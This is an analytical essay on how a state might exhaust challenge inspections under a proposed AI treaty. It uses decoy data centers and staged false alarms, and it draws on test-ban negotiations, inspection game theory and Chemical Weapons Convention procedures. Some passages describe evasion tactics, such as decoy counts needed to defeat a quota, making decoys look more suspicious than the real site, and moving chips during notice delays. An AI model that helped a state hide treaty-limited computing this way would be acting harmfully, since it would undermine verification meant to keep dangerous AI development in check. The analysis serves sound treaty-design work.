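# Decoy Facilities and Staged False Alarms as a Way to Exhaust AI Treaty Inspections

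## Challenge inspections in proposed AI treaties and how decoys could exhaust them

A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site in the territory of one treaty member (the inspected party) at the request of another (the requesting party). Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the global ban on chemical arms, can already request one, and researchers have proposed the same right for a future treaty on artificial intelligence (AI), where the suspected sites would be data centers. Because inspections are intrusive and expensive, a treaty may set an inspection quota, which is the maximum number of inspections a state must accept, or may request, in a given period. A cheating state could try to exhaust this quota by building decoy facilities, which look like prohibited sites but host no prohibited activity. It could also stage construction, traffic, purchases or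 messages that arouse suspicion without any violation at that site.

Suppose a treaty allows twenty inspections a year in one country, where satellite images and informants have turned up twenty suspicious buildings. Nineteen are innocent sites, such as a bank's computer center, warehouses, and a factory with an unusually large power line, but one holds a thousand AI chips that the government never reported. Inspectors can visit all twenty and find the chips. Suppose the government then adds forty decoys, so the list grows to sixty. If analysts cannot tell the buildings apart and choose twenty at random, they have a one-in-three chance of including the real site, so inspectors will most likely use all their visits without finding the chips. Fifty-nine of the listed sites are now false alarms, nineteen accidental and forty induced. The base rate, meaning the share of listed sites that are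 real violations, has fallen from 5% to under 2%.

Real analysts can usually tell some buildings apart, which the example ignores. If they triaged the alarms with simple checks before using any visits, and ruled out twenty decoys, the odds would rise to one in two.

No AI treaty with inspections exists as of December 2026. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November, they agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). President Trump also warned at the November talks that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

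### Why the proposals count chips

Anyone with a copy of an AI model can send it across a border in minutes, because it is software. The chips that train the largest models are much easier to track. MIRI's *Summary*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's short guide to its own draft treaty (May 2026), identifies the bottlenecks in the supply chain: NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and the machines TSMC needs for this come only from the Dutch company ASML. Chips also leave physical traces, such as their power use. One NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip, draws about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, so ten thousand of them need about seven megawatts, not including cooling.

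A treaty could regulate buildings instead and make every state report its larger data centers. The main argument against this, made in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), is that hundreds or thousands of data centers exceed about five megawatts, too many to inspect easily, and some of them run classified government networks. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2024 that more than 80% of the industry's electricity went to non-AI computing, so most of these data centers would contain no AI chips. The building boom since then has surely raised AI's share. Still, a cheating state would be adding its decoys to a large stock of innocent data centers that look similar and that it did not have to build as decoys.

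*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the institute's full draft treaty, which sorts chips by whether a government has reported them. Each party would have 120 days to gather its AI chips into declared facilities and submit a register of their location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, which it would then update at least every 90 days. Inspectors, cameras and power sensors would monitor the declared sites continuously. Parties could not spread their chips across so many sites that monitoring became infeasible. An undeclared facility is a site that holds treaty-limited chips but is missing from the register.

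*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking that reported computing was what its owner claimed from showing that nobody runs unreported computing, whether in a known data center or a hidden one. Decoys affect only the search for hidden sites. That search would start with a serious gap in the records. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough to fill a hundred secret sites with a thousand chips each.

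Some proposals would not send inspectors to look for hidden sites. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats on-site inspection as a distant goal and limits it to the largest clusters, where inspectors might check randomly chosen racks for signs that someone had tampered with remote monitoring. Nuclear inspection also developed slowly, with states settling the International Atomic Energy Agency's model inspection agreement only thirteen years after the agency was founded. Decoys would waste almost no inspections under such a regime because inspectors would not visit unknown buildings, but the regime would rely entirely on spies and satellites to find undeclared facilities.

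### How satellites, informants and inspectors divide the work

National technical means, the treaty term for a state's own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, cover whole countries without anyone's permission. Informants can report on what happens inside buildings. Inspectors come last and settle whether a building is a data center, which is obvious from inside. Scher and colleagues rate how useful each method would be to foreign verifiers at different cluster sizes, measured in H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of one H100 chip). The table lists their ratings alongside the time a cluster would need to reach 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the threshold above which the draft bans a training run.

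| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Satellites and aircraft | Power monitoring | Whistleblowers | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 days | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | somewhat useful | no rating | very useful | very useful |
| 100 | 117 days | no rating | no rating | very useful | very useful |
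| 16 | 2 years | no rating | no rating | very useful | somewhat useful |

Remote sensing stops being effective for sites with fewer than roughly a thousand chips. Detecting smaller sites depends on whistleblowers, and researchers disagree about how well that works. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programs unclear because it depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. Their caution seems more justified for small sites, which a few trusted technicians could run. They also treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods, though they have in mind violations that use thousands of chips for months. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need further research and testing.

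Innocent sites could strain this system even if no country cheats. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting all aluminum smelters, which draw about as much power as a large data center, to check that none has been secretly converted into one. They would also investigate desalination plants. If such visits counted as challenge inspections, a country with more than twenty smelters would use up a year's allowance on smelters alone. The draft also provides for on-site inspections during the initial round-up of chips, and it is not obvious which visits would count toward the limit.

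### The inspection rules in the MIRI draft

Article X of the draft, modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, sets the rules for challenge inspections. A party with "credible information" about dangerous AI activities can request an inspection from the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The Council can seek more information, propose an inspection or drop the matter. An inspection requires the consensus of the Council's members, so either government can block a visit to its own territory. Once the Council calls for an inspection, the inspected party has 24 hours to grant access. In the meantime, other parties may monitor the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The inspectors must be acceptable to both the requesting party and the inspected party, and the treaty's technical staff keep lists of approved names so that choosing inspectors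 does not delay the visit.

The quota is twenty challenge inspections per year in any one party's territory, and the Council can change it by consensus. All accusers share those twenty, with no limit on how many each may request, so one credulous or careless government could use up visits that another needed.

The 24 hours also start later than they might appear to, because Article X sets no deadline for the Council's deliberations. A state that first raises its concern through the draft's separate dispute procedure gives the accused state 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. Removing a thousand chips unseen in that time would be hard if satellites were already monitoring the site, but much easier if analysts were busy with forty other buildings.

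The threshold for a violation is low. Any set of AI chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared facility if the chips share a site, a fast network or a common workload. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one undeclared building would break this rule. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which MIRI compares to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. The drafters chose the threshold so that legal, unmonitored hardware would need two years to reach the banned scale of training, and hobbyists would almost never exceed it by accident. They concede that finding clusters gets difficult below about a hundred chips, and they expect the threshold to be hard to enforce.

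Because the threshold is low, almost any building with a decent power supply could hold enough chips to violate the treaty. An inspection that finds no chips clears that building but provides very little evidence about whether the country is complying elsewhere.

A quota of twenty visits a year looks small given how fast the hardware is. Spread evenly, the visits would be about eighteen days apart, and a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents could reach the banned scale in twelve days. A single wasted visit could therefore leave enough time for an entire prohibited training run, although a later inspection could still find the chips.

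### Three aims of a decoy campaign

A state might build decoys or stage suspicious activity to use up inspections, take up analysts' attention, or discredit the states that accuse it. One dummy building could serve all three purposes, but each is achieved under different conditions.

Decoys can exhaust challenge inspections only if the treaty caps the number of inspections and other states request visits to the decoys. Under the MIRI draft, a country that had received twenty challenge inspections would face no more until the quota renewed, unless the Council agreed to raise the limit. A cheating state would then know that no inspector could demand entry for some months. Satellites and informants could still expose it, and other states could still impose sanctions or, as a last resort, use force under Article XII.

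False alarms can use up analysts' time and attention before any inspection takes place. Under the draft, national intelligence agencies and whistleblowers send their findings to a central Information Consolidation division, whose analysis helps the Council decide which suspicions warrant an inspection. Each alarm takes someone hours or days of work with images, sales records and interviews. People who have chased many false alarms also tend to respond more slowly and less carefully to the next one, a decline known as alert fatigue. A larger inspection quota would not fix this, because analysts do this work before any inspection.

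Discrediting an accuser, by contrast, depends on an inspection taking place and other governments hearing the result. One well-publicized visit to an empty hall might be enough. The draft requires credible information, and governments judge credibility partly by track record, so a state with several failed accusations would have trouble getting its next request approved. The quota renews each year, but this damage would last longer. Honest informants could also lose credibility if their true report about a real site arrived after a series of false ones.

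These aims can conflict. A quick visit that exposes a decoy uses up one of the inspectors' allotted inspections, but it also lets analysts rule out a building. Decoys and false alarms drain attention best when suspicions stay unresolved, but they damage an accuser's reputation only when those suspicions are resolved publicly.

A state that builds decoys accepts that its real data center may be on the list of suspicious buildings and makes the list longer, instead of hiding the site to keep it off. Article X of the draft forbids deliberate concealment that impedes other states' satellites and sensors, but the draft has no matching rule for decoys. Because a dummy data center conceals nothing on its own plot, the inspected party could argue that the ban does not apply. An accuser could reply that the dummy still impedes verification by drawing satellites away from the real site.

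The best tactic probably depends on the size of the violation. A hundred chips in an office basement can't be seen from orbit, so decoys would only draw attention to the country. A site with 100,000 chips is so conspicuous that foreign intelligence agencies would likely know about it before the treaty took effect. Decoys would be most useful in between, at perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 chips, where a site is big enough to attract suspicion but small enough to resemble many innocent buildings.

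## What game theory says about scarce inspections and false targets

How much a decoy helps a cheating state depends on how many look-alikes already exist and how many visits the inspectors can make. Diplomats argued over this problem between 1958 and 1963, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Underground explosions and earthquakes produce similar seismic signals, so an earthquake that seismologists could not identify looked like a possible secret test and had the same effect as a decoy, although no state had arranged it.

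### Three inspections or seven

In 1958 an expert conference in Geneva estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton underground test, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* The CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* projected perhaps 100 requests for inspection a year. Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003) traces the early American figure of 20 inspections a year to the idea of sampling 20% of the unidentified events on Soviet territory. At that rate, a secret test that looked like an earthquake would have had about a one-in-five chance of being inspected.

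The American figure then fell quickly. In December 1962, Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) said that Washington had come down from 12–20 inspections to 8–10, and asked Moscow to move up from 2 or 3. By the spring the United States was asking for 7 and the Soviet Union would not go above 3. Kennedy would have considered 6 or even 5, Burr and Montford write, but the talks failed. The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but left underground tests legal.

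In January 1963, the Soviet diplomat Nikolai Fedorenko asked the Americans for specific values linking the inspection quota to the quality of the seismic stations, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*. William Foster, who directed the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said the quota depended on the number of unidentified events, but he doubted that an exact formula existed and said political judgment was also involved. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, draws on the episode for AI verification and reads both governments' numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty each would accept.

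Foster also explained that, with three inspections a year, the United States would have to save one almost until the end of each year, leaving two for the other months. A later Western offer would have eased this problem. Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, an April 1963 newspaper report, cites unnamed sources who said that the two Western governments had proposed about 30 inspections over seven years. Pooling the quota would let inspectors make more visits in a year with many suspicious events, and they would need a reserve only toward the end of the seven years.

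Washington worked as hard to shorten the list of suspicious events as to raise the quota. Kennedy wanted automatic seismic stations inside the most earthquake-prone regions, where they could identify more events as natural. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Eighth Meeting* (1963) lists the conditions attached to the offer of seven inspections. Events deeper than 60 kilometers, certain large events in the deep ocean, and the foreshocks and aftershocks of both would not qualify for inspection. The requesting party would receive data from the host country before deciding whether to use a visit. If the host closed off a sensitive military installation in the area, the requesting party could cancel the visit without using up part of its quota.

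At the same meeting, Romania's delegate disputed the count of earthquakes. He quoted American politicians who had admitted that American scientists relied on records from 1932 to 1936 and greatly overestimated the number. An inflated count makes a large inspection quota look necessary, so negotiators of an AI treaty would probably also argue over how many innocent data centers resemble a hidden one.

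By 1965 better detection had made three inspections a year as useful as seven would have been in 1963, according to a history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968). The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, still objected that the Soviet Union could conduct tests that instruments would not detect, and that would therefore never prompt a request for inspection. Their objection applies to AI too, since a quota of inspections doesn't help against a cluster too small to make the list of suspicious sites.

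### Dresher's inspection game

Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the American defense research institute RAND, had already worked out a version of the formula that Fedorenko wanted. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) considered an inspector who may examine a fixed number of items or events, such as seismic events under a test ban. He warned that the inspected side might tamper with the population the inspector samples from. Adding decoys is one way to do that.

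In Dresher's game, n suspicious events occur one after another, and the inspector has m inspections to spread over them. At each event, the inspector decides whether to use an inspection, and a state decides whether to violate the treaty. The state can violate at most once. It knows how many inspections have been used, but not whether the inspector will use one on the current event. It scores +1 for a missed violation, −1 for a violation that the inspector catches, and 0 if it never violates the treaty. The inspector's score is the negative of the state's.

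Let v(n,m) be the score the state can expect when both sides play as well as possible. If no inspections remain, the state violates safely, so v(n,0) = 1. If the inspector has enough inspections for every remaining event, the state stays legal and v(n,m) = 0. In between, the state's possible scores at the current event are:

| | State stays legal for now | State violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | v(n−1, m−1) | −1 |
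| Inspector does not visit | v(n−1, m) | +1 |

Neither side can afford to be predictable. If the state knew that a visit was coming it would wait, and if it knew that no visit was coming it would violate. The inspector therefore visits with a probability p that makes the state's two options equally good:

p · v(n−1, m−1) + (1−p) · v(n−1, m) = −p + (1−p) = 1 − 2p

Both sides of this equation equal v(n,m). Solving for p and substituting gives the recursion:

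v(n,m) = [v(n−1, m−1) + v(n−1, m)] / [2 + v(n−1, m−1) − v(n−1, m)]

With two events and one inspection, the formula gives (1 + 0) / (2 + 1 − 0) = 1/3, and the inspector visits the first event with probability 1/3. A state that violates at the first event scores −1 a third of the time and +1 otherwise, for an average of 1/3. If the state waits, the inspection has already been used a third of the time, and the state can then violate safely and score +1. Otherwise it stays legal and scores 0, so its average is again 1/3.

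The recursion has an exact solution. Writing C(n,m) for the number of ways to choose m items from n:

v(n,m) = C(n−1, m) / [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,m)]

Von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2016) proves a more general formula that reduces to this one when the state plans a single violation and the penalty equals the gain. Ferguson and Melolidakis's *On the Inspection Game* restates the same game with scores from 0 to 1, where legal behavior scores one half.

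With one inspection, the formula simplifies to (n−1)/(n+1), so the state's expected score rises from 1/3 at two events to 9/11, or about 0.82, at ten. The table gives values for a single inspection, for the two test-ban offers, and for the twenty challenge inspections a year in MIRI's draft treaty.

| Suspicious events | 1 inspection | 3 inspections | 7 inspections | 20 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
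| 10 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| 60 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.61 |

The difference between three and seven inspections mattered a lot if there were twenty unidentified earthquakes a year, but much less if there were a hundred. Reducing the number of unidentified events could help as much as adding inspections. In 1965 the U.S. disarmament agency thought a new seismic network could identify all but about nine events a year above magnitude 4.5. Three inspections for nine events give the state a payoff of 0.43, almost the same as seven inspections for twenty-three events.

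Decoys increase n. Under a quota of twenty, a country with twenty suspicious sites gains nothing by cheating in this game. Adding twenty decoys raises its expected score to only 0.11, but another twenty raise it to 0.36. A few decoys therefore achieve little against a large quota, and a state would have to build many more decoys than there are visits. Under a quota of one, the first few decoys account for most of the increase in the expected score.

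These values depend heavily on the penalty, which Dresher set equal to the gain from a missed violation. Von Stengel's formula allows any penalty: if it is b times the gain, the state's expected score with one inspection and n events is (n−1)/(n+b). With a penalty of ten times the gain, the state's score over ten events is 0.45 instead of 0.82. Over a hundred events it is still 0.90, so a state with enough convincing decoys can overcome a severe penalty.

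Von Stengel also considers a state that can violate repeatedly until an inspector catches it. The inspector's best plan is the same however many violations the state intends. This is useful for treaty inspectors, who would rarely know whether they had already missed a violation.

*The Upper Risk of an Inspection Agreement* (Ruckle, 1992) uses the value of such a game to compare treaty proposals. The same method could be used for AI treaties if the negotiators agreed on n.

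### Announcing the odds of an inspection

In Dresher's game, anything bad for the state is good for the inspector. Real inspectors would rather find that nobody had cheated, because even a violation they catch is one the treaty failed to prevent. The mathematician Michael Maschler changed the scores accordingly in 1966 and found that the inspector could then gain by announcing a plan in advance, which game theorists call inspector leadership. The inspector announces the probability of a visit and commits to it. A roulette wheel or another device whose odds the state can check then decides whether each visit happens, so the state can't know the decision in advance.

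The inspector uses the same probabilities as before, but the state now complies as long as any inspections remain and violates once they run out. Von Stengel proves this for repeated violations as well. Suppose there are ten events and three inspections, a caught violation is half as bad for the inspector as a missed one, and the penalty equals the gain. By his formulas, the inspector's expected loss is 0.84 without a commitment and 0.48 with one.

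Under leadership, v(n,m) is also the probability that the inspector uses up the quota before the last event, because the state violates only in that case. With twenty inspections, this happens 11% of the time if there are forty suspicious sites and 61% of the time if there are a hundred. Announcing the odds therefore deters cheating only until the quota is exhausted, and a decoy campaign aims to exhaust it.

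Foster's plan to save an inspection for the end of the year makes some sense because the state complies while one remains, but a state that knew about the plan could treat the last inspection as unavailable until December. With one inspection and ten events, the best plan gives each of the first nine events a 1/11 chance of a visit and the last event a 2/11 chance. The inspector usually uses the inspection before the last event, and the state can never be sure that acting is safe.

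Commitment is also difficult in practice. If the announced odds deter the state from cheating, each visit looks like a waste of money, and the inspector is tempted to skip it. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could set an overall frequency of inspections and use a public randomizing device. MIRI's draft has no such device, and because its Executive Council must agree to every inspection, a requesting party could not promise that every randomly selected visit would take place.

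### One hundred look-alikes and twenty visits

Earthquakes come one at a time, whereas a list of suspicious buildings may be available all at once. Suppose one real site stands among N look-alikes, counting the real one, and inspectors choose q of them at random. The real site is among those they visit with probability q/N. If they recognize the violation with probability d once they arrive, then:

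chance of detection = d × q/N

If inspectors can visit twenty of a hundred sites and have a 90% chance of recognizing the real facility when they visit it, their chance of detecting it is 18%. Perfect recognition would raise that chance only to 20%, while doubling the number of visits or halving the number of sites would double it to 36%. Halving the number of sites may be much cheaper if analysts can rule out buildings from satellite images or electricity records.

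If triage removes 80% of the 99 false targets and never removes the real site, about 20 false targets remain on average, and inspectors can visit almost every site left on the list. The chance of detection rises to about 87%. It is closer to 83% if the number of remaining false targets varies randomly, because in some years the list would be longer than the quota. Each remaining site still has less than a 5% chance of being the real one, so nearly all the visits find nothing even when the system works well.

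Analysts will sometimes discard the real site too. If they do so 10% of the time, the chance of detection falls from 87% to 78%. At 30% it is 61%, and at 50% it is 43%. Analysts would have to discard the real site about 79% of the time before inspectors did no better than by choosing at random from the full list. When decoys greatly outnumber visits, even a fairly inaccurate filter is worth using.

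A stricter filter can still lower the chance of detection. Suppose analysts remove 95% of the false targets but also remove the real site 30% of the time. Only about six sites remain, so inspectors can visit them all with fourteen visits left over, but their chance of detection is just 63%. They would do better to keep enough sites on the list to fill the whole quota, or to use the spare visits on buildings the analysts had ruled out.

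The cheating state can respond by building more decoys. If triage still removes 80% of false targets, a list of 500 sites shrinks to about 101, and detection falls back to 18%. The state therefore needs five times as many look-alikes to undo the filter's effect. Whether it would build them depends on what decoys and inspections cost, and on how many look-alikes the country already had.

### Inspectors who make mistakes

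Inspectors may miss a real violation or report one where there is none. Rinderle added both errors to Dresher's game, as von Stengel notes. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) reviews other such models, including work by Avenhaus and Canty on sequential inspections with both kinds of error. In one approach, the inspector finds the test that misses the fewest violations at a fixed rate of false alarms, assuming that the violator hides as well as possible. The inspector then chooses the rate that gives the best overall result.

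False alarms during a visit are probably a minor problem for AI treaties because a hall full of chips is easy to recognize from the inside. They were a bigger problem for test-ban inspectors, who might have had to search up to 500 square kilometers for signs of an explosion. For data centers, most errors would come earlier, when analysts decide which buildings look suspicious.

The timing of detection also matters. *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992) points out that if neither side cares when a violation is detected, the inspector can work out the best test from just the overall probabilities of a false alarm and a missed violation. That assumption fits AI treaties poorly, since a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents could finish a banned training run in twelve days.

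Kolokoltsov and colleagues also give a formula for how often inspectors must visit to deter a violation. Let l be the state's gain from a missed violation, f the penalty if inspectors catch it, and d the chance that a visit succeeds. The state has nothing to gain from cheating if the probability of a visit is at least l / [d(l + f)]. With a gain of 1, a penalty of 4 and a 90% success rate, the real site must face at least a 22% chance of a visit. If visits succeed only 45% of the time, the minimum rises to 44%.

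Their formula also gives the number of sites above which a quota no longer deters cheating. Twenty visits spread at random over N sites give each site a 20/N chance of being visited, so with these numbers the quota deters cheating up to 90 sites. A country with 50 innocent look-alikes and one real site would need about 40 decoys to make cheating worthwhile. If the penalty were twenty times the gain instead of four, the limit would be 378 sites, and the country would need more than 300 decoys. Treaty designers can therefore make decoys less useful by raising the penalty as well as by allowing more visits, as long as the cheating state believes the penalty will be imposed.

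### Searching among false targets

Decoys would still do harm even if inspections were unlimited, because each decoy takes time to check. Search theory, a branch of mathematics that grew out of hunting submarines, studies this delay. Lawrence Stone and James Stanshine worked on searches with false targets in the early 1970s, and Kalbaugh returned to the subject in the early 1990s. In this kind of model, a broad search turns up contacts, and the searcher must investigate a contact to learn whether it is the target or something else, such as a rock. Investigating false contacts leaves less time for the rest of the search.

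If one of a hundred identical-looking sites is real and a single team inspects them in random order, spending two days on each, it will take an average of 101 days to find the real one. With twenty sites, it will take an average of 21 days. Both averages are longer than a twelve-day training run, though ten teams could inspect a hundred sites in about the time one team would need for ten.

Searchers can do better than a random order if the sites differ. The usual rule is to start with the site with the highest chance of success per day of work, which is the probability that the site is real times the chance of recognizing it, divided by the days a check takes. A building with a 10% chance of being real that takes one day to check should come before one with a 30% chance that takes five days. But a state that knows the rule can exploit it by making its decoys look promising and quick to check,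 and its real site look doubtful and slow.

The false contacts in such models are usually placed at random. *Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (Kuhle, 2024) studies decoys that an opponent sends on purpose. Two players each prepare one of two actions and receive a partly reliable signal about what the other is preparing. In this game, decoys are most valuable against an opponent who can force the contest to start at any moment. A requesting party is in roughly that position, since it picks the time and place of a challenge inspection.

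If that opponent would normally read the preparations correctly 80% of the time, and a misleading signal replaces the real one in a fifth of cases, the opponent's success rate falls to 64%. But the deceiver can't keep lowering that rate by lying more often. Once false signals get through more than 37.5% of the time, an opponent who knows about the deception could do better than chance by believing the opposite of each signal. The deceiver then has to send a true signal sometimes. For a treaty cheat, this could mean letting the real site look as suspicious as the decoys, since a building that looked unusually innocent might attract attention once analysts knew that the suspicious ones were dummies. However, Kuhle's game has only two options, and believing the opposite would help much less with a hundred buildings.

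### Which assumptions favor the deceiver

The 18% figure rests on several assumptions that help the cheating state. The decoys look exactly like the real site, cost nothing, and carry no penalty when inspectors expose them. Inspectors also learn nothing from exposing one, although in practice analysts who found a fake cooling system at one site would know what to look for at the next. Finally, inspections are the only way to catch the state, whereas in practice an informant could identify the real site among the hundred buildings.

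Assuming there is only one real site also favors the state. Suppose the state splits its chips among five sites out of a hundred. Inspectors who make twenty random visits and always recognize a violation have a 68% chance of finding at least one, compared with 20% for a single site. Smaller sites are harder to notice from outside, so a state that spreads its chips might escape suspicion more often, but it would get less protection from decoys.

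Other assumptions favor the inspectors. One is that the real site is always on the list, which the Joint Chiefs disputed. Another is that nobody removes the chips between the request and the visit. A third is that the requesting party can choose sites at random. But a council that demands evidence might approve visits to the most suspicious-looking buildings first, and a competent deceiver would make sure those were decoys.

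The biggest difference from the test-ban problem is that data centers stay where they are. An earthquake is a single event, and evidence of a nuclear test fades, but inspectors who miss a suspicious building this year can visit it next year. Suppose they face the same hundred sites every year and never return to one they have cleared. Twenty visits a year would cover the whole list in five years, with a 90% chance of detection. But a state that knew this could move its chips into a cleared building after the first year, and inspectors would never find them there. If inspectors instead choose at random from all hundred sites every year, the chance of detection over five years is about 63% wherever the chips are, and satellites or informants might also detect each move. Under either approach, the state could finish many banned training runs within those five years.

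## How existing treaties ration inspections and deter frivolous requests

The two global treaties that let members demand short-notice inspections, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, limit them through votes, evidence requirements and penalties for abuse rather than a yearly quota. These rules mostly protect states from accusers who might use inspections to spy or harass. Neither treaty has a rule about a state that deliberately provokes an accusation.

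### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives every member the right to request an inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The member sends its request to the Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, and to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention. The request must describe the suspected violation and include all appropriate information behind the suspicion. The Director-General checks that the request is complete but does not have to judge whether the suspicion is true.

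The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping it takes three-quarters of all members, or 31 votes, and neither of the two states involved may vote. Absences and abstentions therefore help the requesting party. If both states sit on the Council, 39 members can vote, so the inspection goes ahead if any nine of them are absent or abstain. In *The Challenge Inspection System of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), Asada concludes that an inspection would follow a request almost automatically.

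The convention's verification annex, reproduced in FAS's *Part X. Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the rest of the timetable for an undeclared site:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Inspected party learns the location | at least 12 hours before inspectors reach the country's point of entry |
| Inspected party starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after inspectors reach the point of entry |
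| Inspectors reach the edge of the site | 36 hours after they reach the point of entry |
| Inspectors get inside | 108 hours after they reach the point of entry |
| Inspection ends | after 84 hours, unless the inspected party agrees to more |
| Final report | 30 days after the inspection |

The inspected party may thus have about five days between learning the location and giving inspectors access. Asada cites experts who found this delay tolerable because chemical weapons production is very hard to clean up, and modern equipment can detect traces even in a scrubbed reaction vessel. AI chips leave no such residue, and in five days the owners of a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents could complete about 40% of a banned training run or remove the chips.

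Inspectors may check vehicles leaving the site, but not people or their personal cars. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reports on an expert workshop that discussed this gap. In one trial inspection of a chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left at a change of shift, and the inspectors could concentrate only on tankers and large trucks carrying drums. Chips would be easier to smuggle out than drums of chemicals, since dozens of chips could fit in one car.

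Inspectors who arrived after a real data center's operators had removed the chips would find only racks, power lines and cooling equipment. A good decoy would look the same, so they might be unable to tell which they had visited. A five-day delay would therefore make data centers much harder to assess through on-site inspection.

Part X also lets the inspected party cover sensitive equipment, such as computer systems. That is reasonable when inspectors are looking for nerve agents, but an AI treaty that copied this rule would let a state cover the computers that inspectors needed to examine. The state would still have to make every reasonable effort to show that the covered objects had nothing to do with the suspected violation.

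The inspected party can also enlarge the search area. If it rejects the requested perimeter, it may propose a wider one. If 72 hours of talks at the site bring no agreement, the wider perimeter becomes final. The inspectors then have more buildings to search in the same 84 hours, which Tucker's workshop compared to looking for a needle in a haystack. The two sides may also agree to let inspectors enter only a certain number of buildings, with the inspectors choosing which ones. If they could enter five of twenty identical halls, they would have a one-in-four chance of picking the one with the chips. Decoys could therefore work inside a single large campus, even after the accuser had identified the right site.

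### A queue instead of a quota

Even without a quota on inspections, decoys can occupy all the available inspectors. Part X seems to have been written with this risk in mind. Before making a request, a state may ask the Director-General whether the staff can act on it immediately, and he answers these questions in the order they arrive. If the staff can no longer keep up, he may ask the Council to improve the situation in the future. The rule creates a queue but has no provision for moving a more urgent case to the front.

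Tucker's workshop used a fictional case to estimate the burden of a challenge inspection. A 700-acre chemical complex required 30 inspectors from a staff of about 200, so six such inspections at once would have occupied almost all of them. The available flights could carry only ten inspectors each. The organization had no separate budget for challenge inspections, so this one would have forced it to cut routine visits to chemical plants. A data center would probably need a smaller team, because the inspectors would not have to take chemical samples. With ten people per team, the same staff could inspect twenty sites at once but would have nobody left for other work.

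Paperwork is another constraint, and a state that neglects it can slow inspectors down without building anything. In May 2025, 51 of the convention's 193 members had not designated a point of entry for inspectors, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Another 29 offered inspectors visas valid for a year or less, although the convention requires two years, and 107 had supplied no information about radio frequencies.

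### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

The OPCW reports that, as of July 2025, no member had requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Mathews, an Australian who helped draft the convention, recalls that in 1992 some people expected at least three or four requests a year in the early years.

By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, and Cuba had accused the United States of violating it at Guantánamo Bay, but neither accuser asked for an inspection. According to Tucker, governments hold back for several reasons, including the risk of a retaliatory inspection and the need to protect intelligence sources. Greengarden, in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020), adds that they fear an inspection will find nothing, which would let the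 suspect claim innocence and discredit the inspectors.

Greengarden's main example is Syria. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at three Syrian sites that they linked to chemical weapons, although they could have requested an inspection. OPCW inspectors had already visited one of the sites, the Barzah research center, under a separate arrangement and found no violation. But Syria had postponed the first visit, citing security, and had more than five weeks in total to prepare. Greengarden argues that this was long enough to move or hide evidence, so the inspectors' result proved little.

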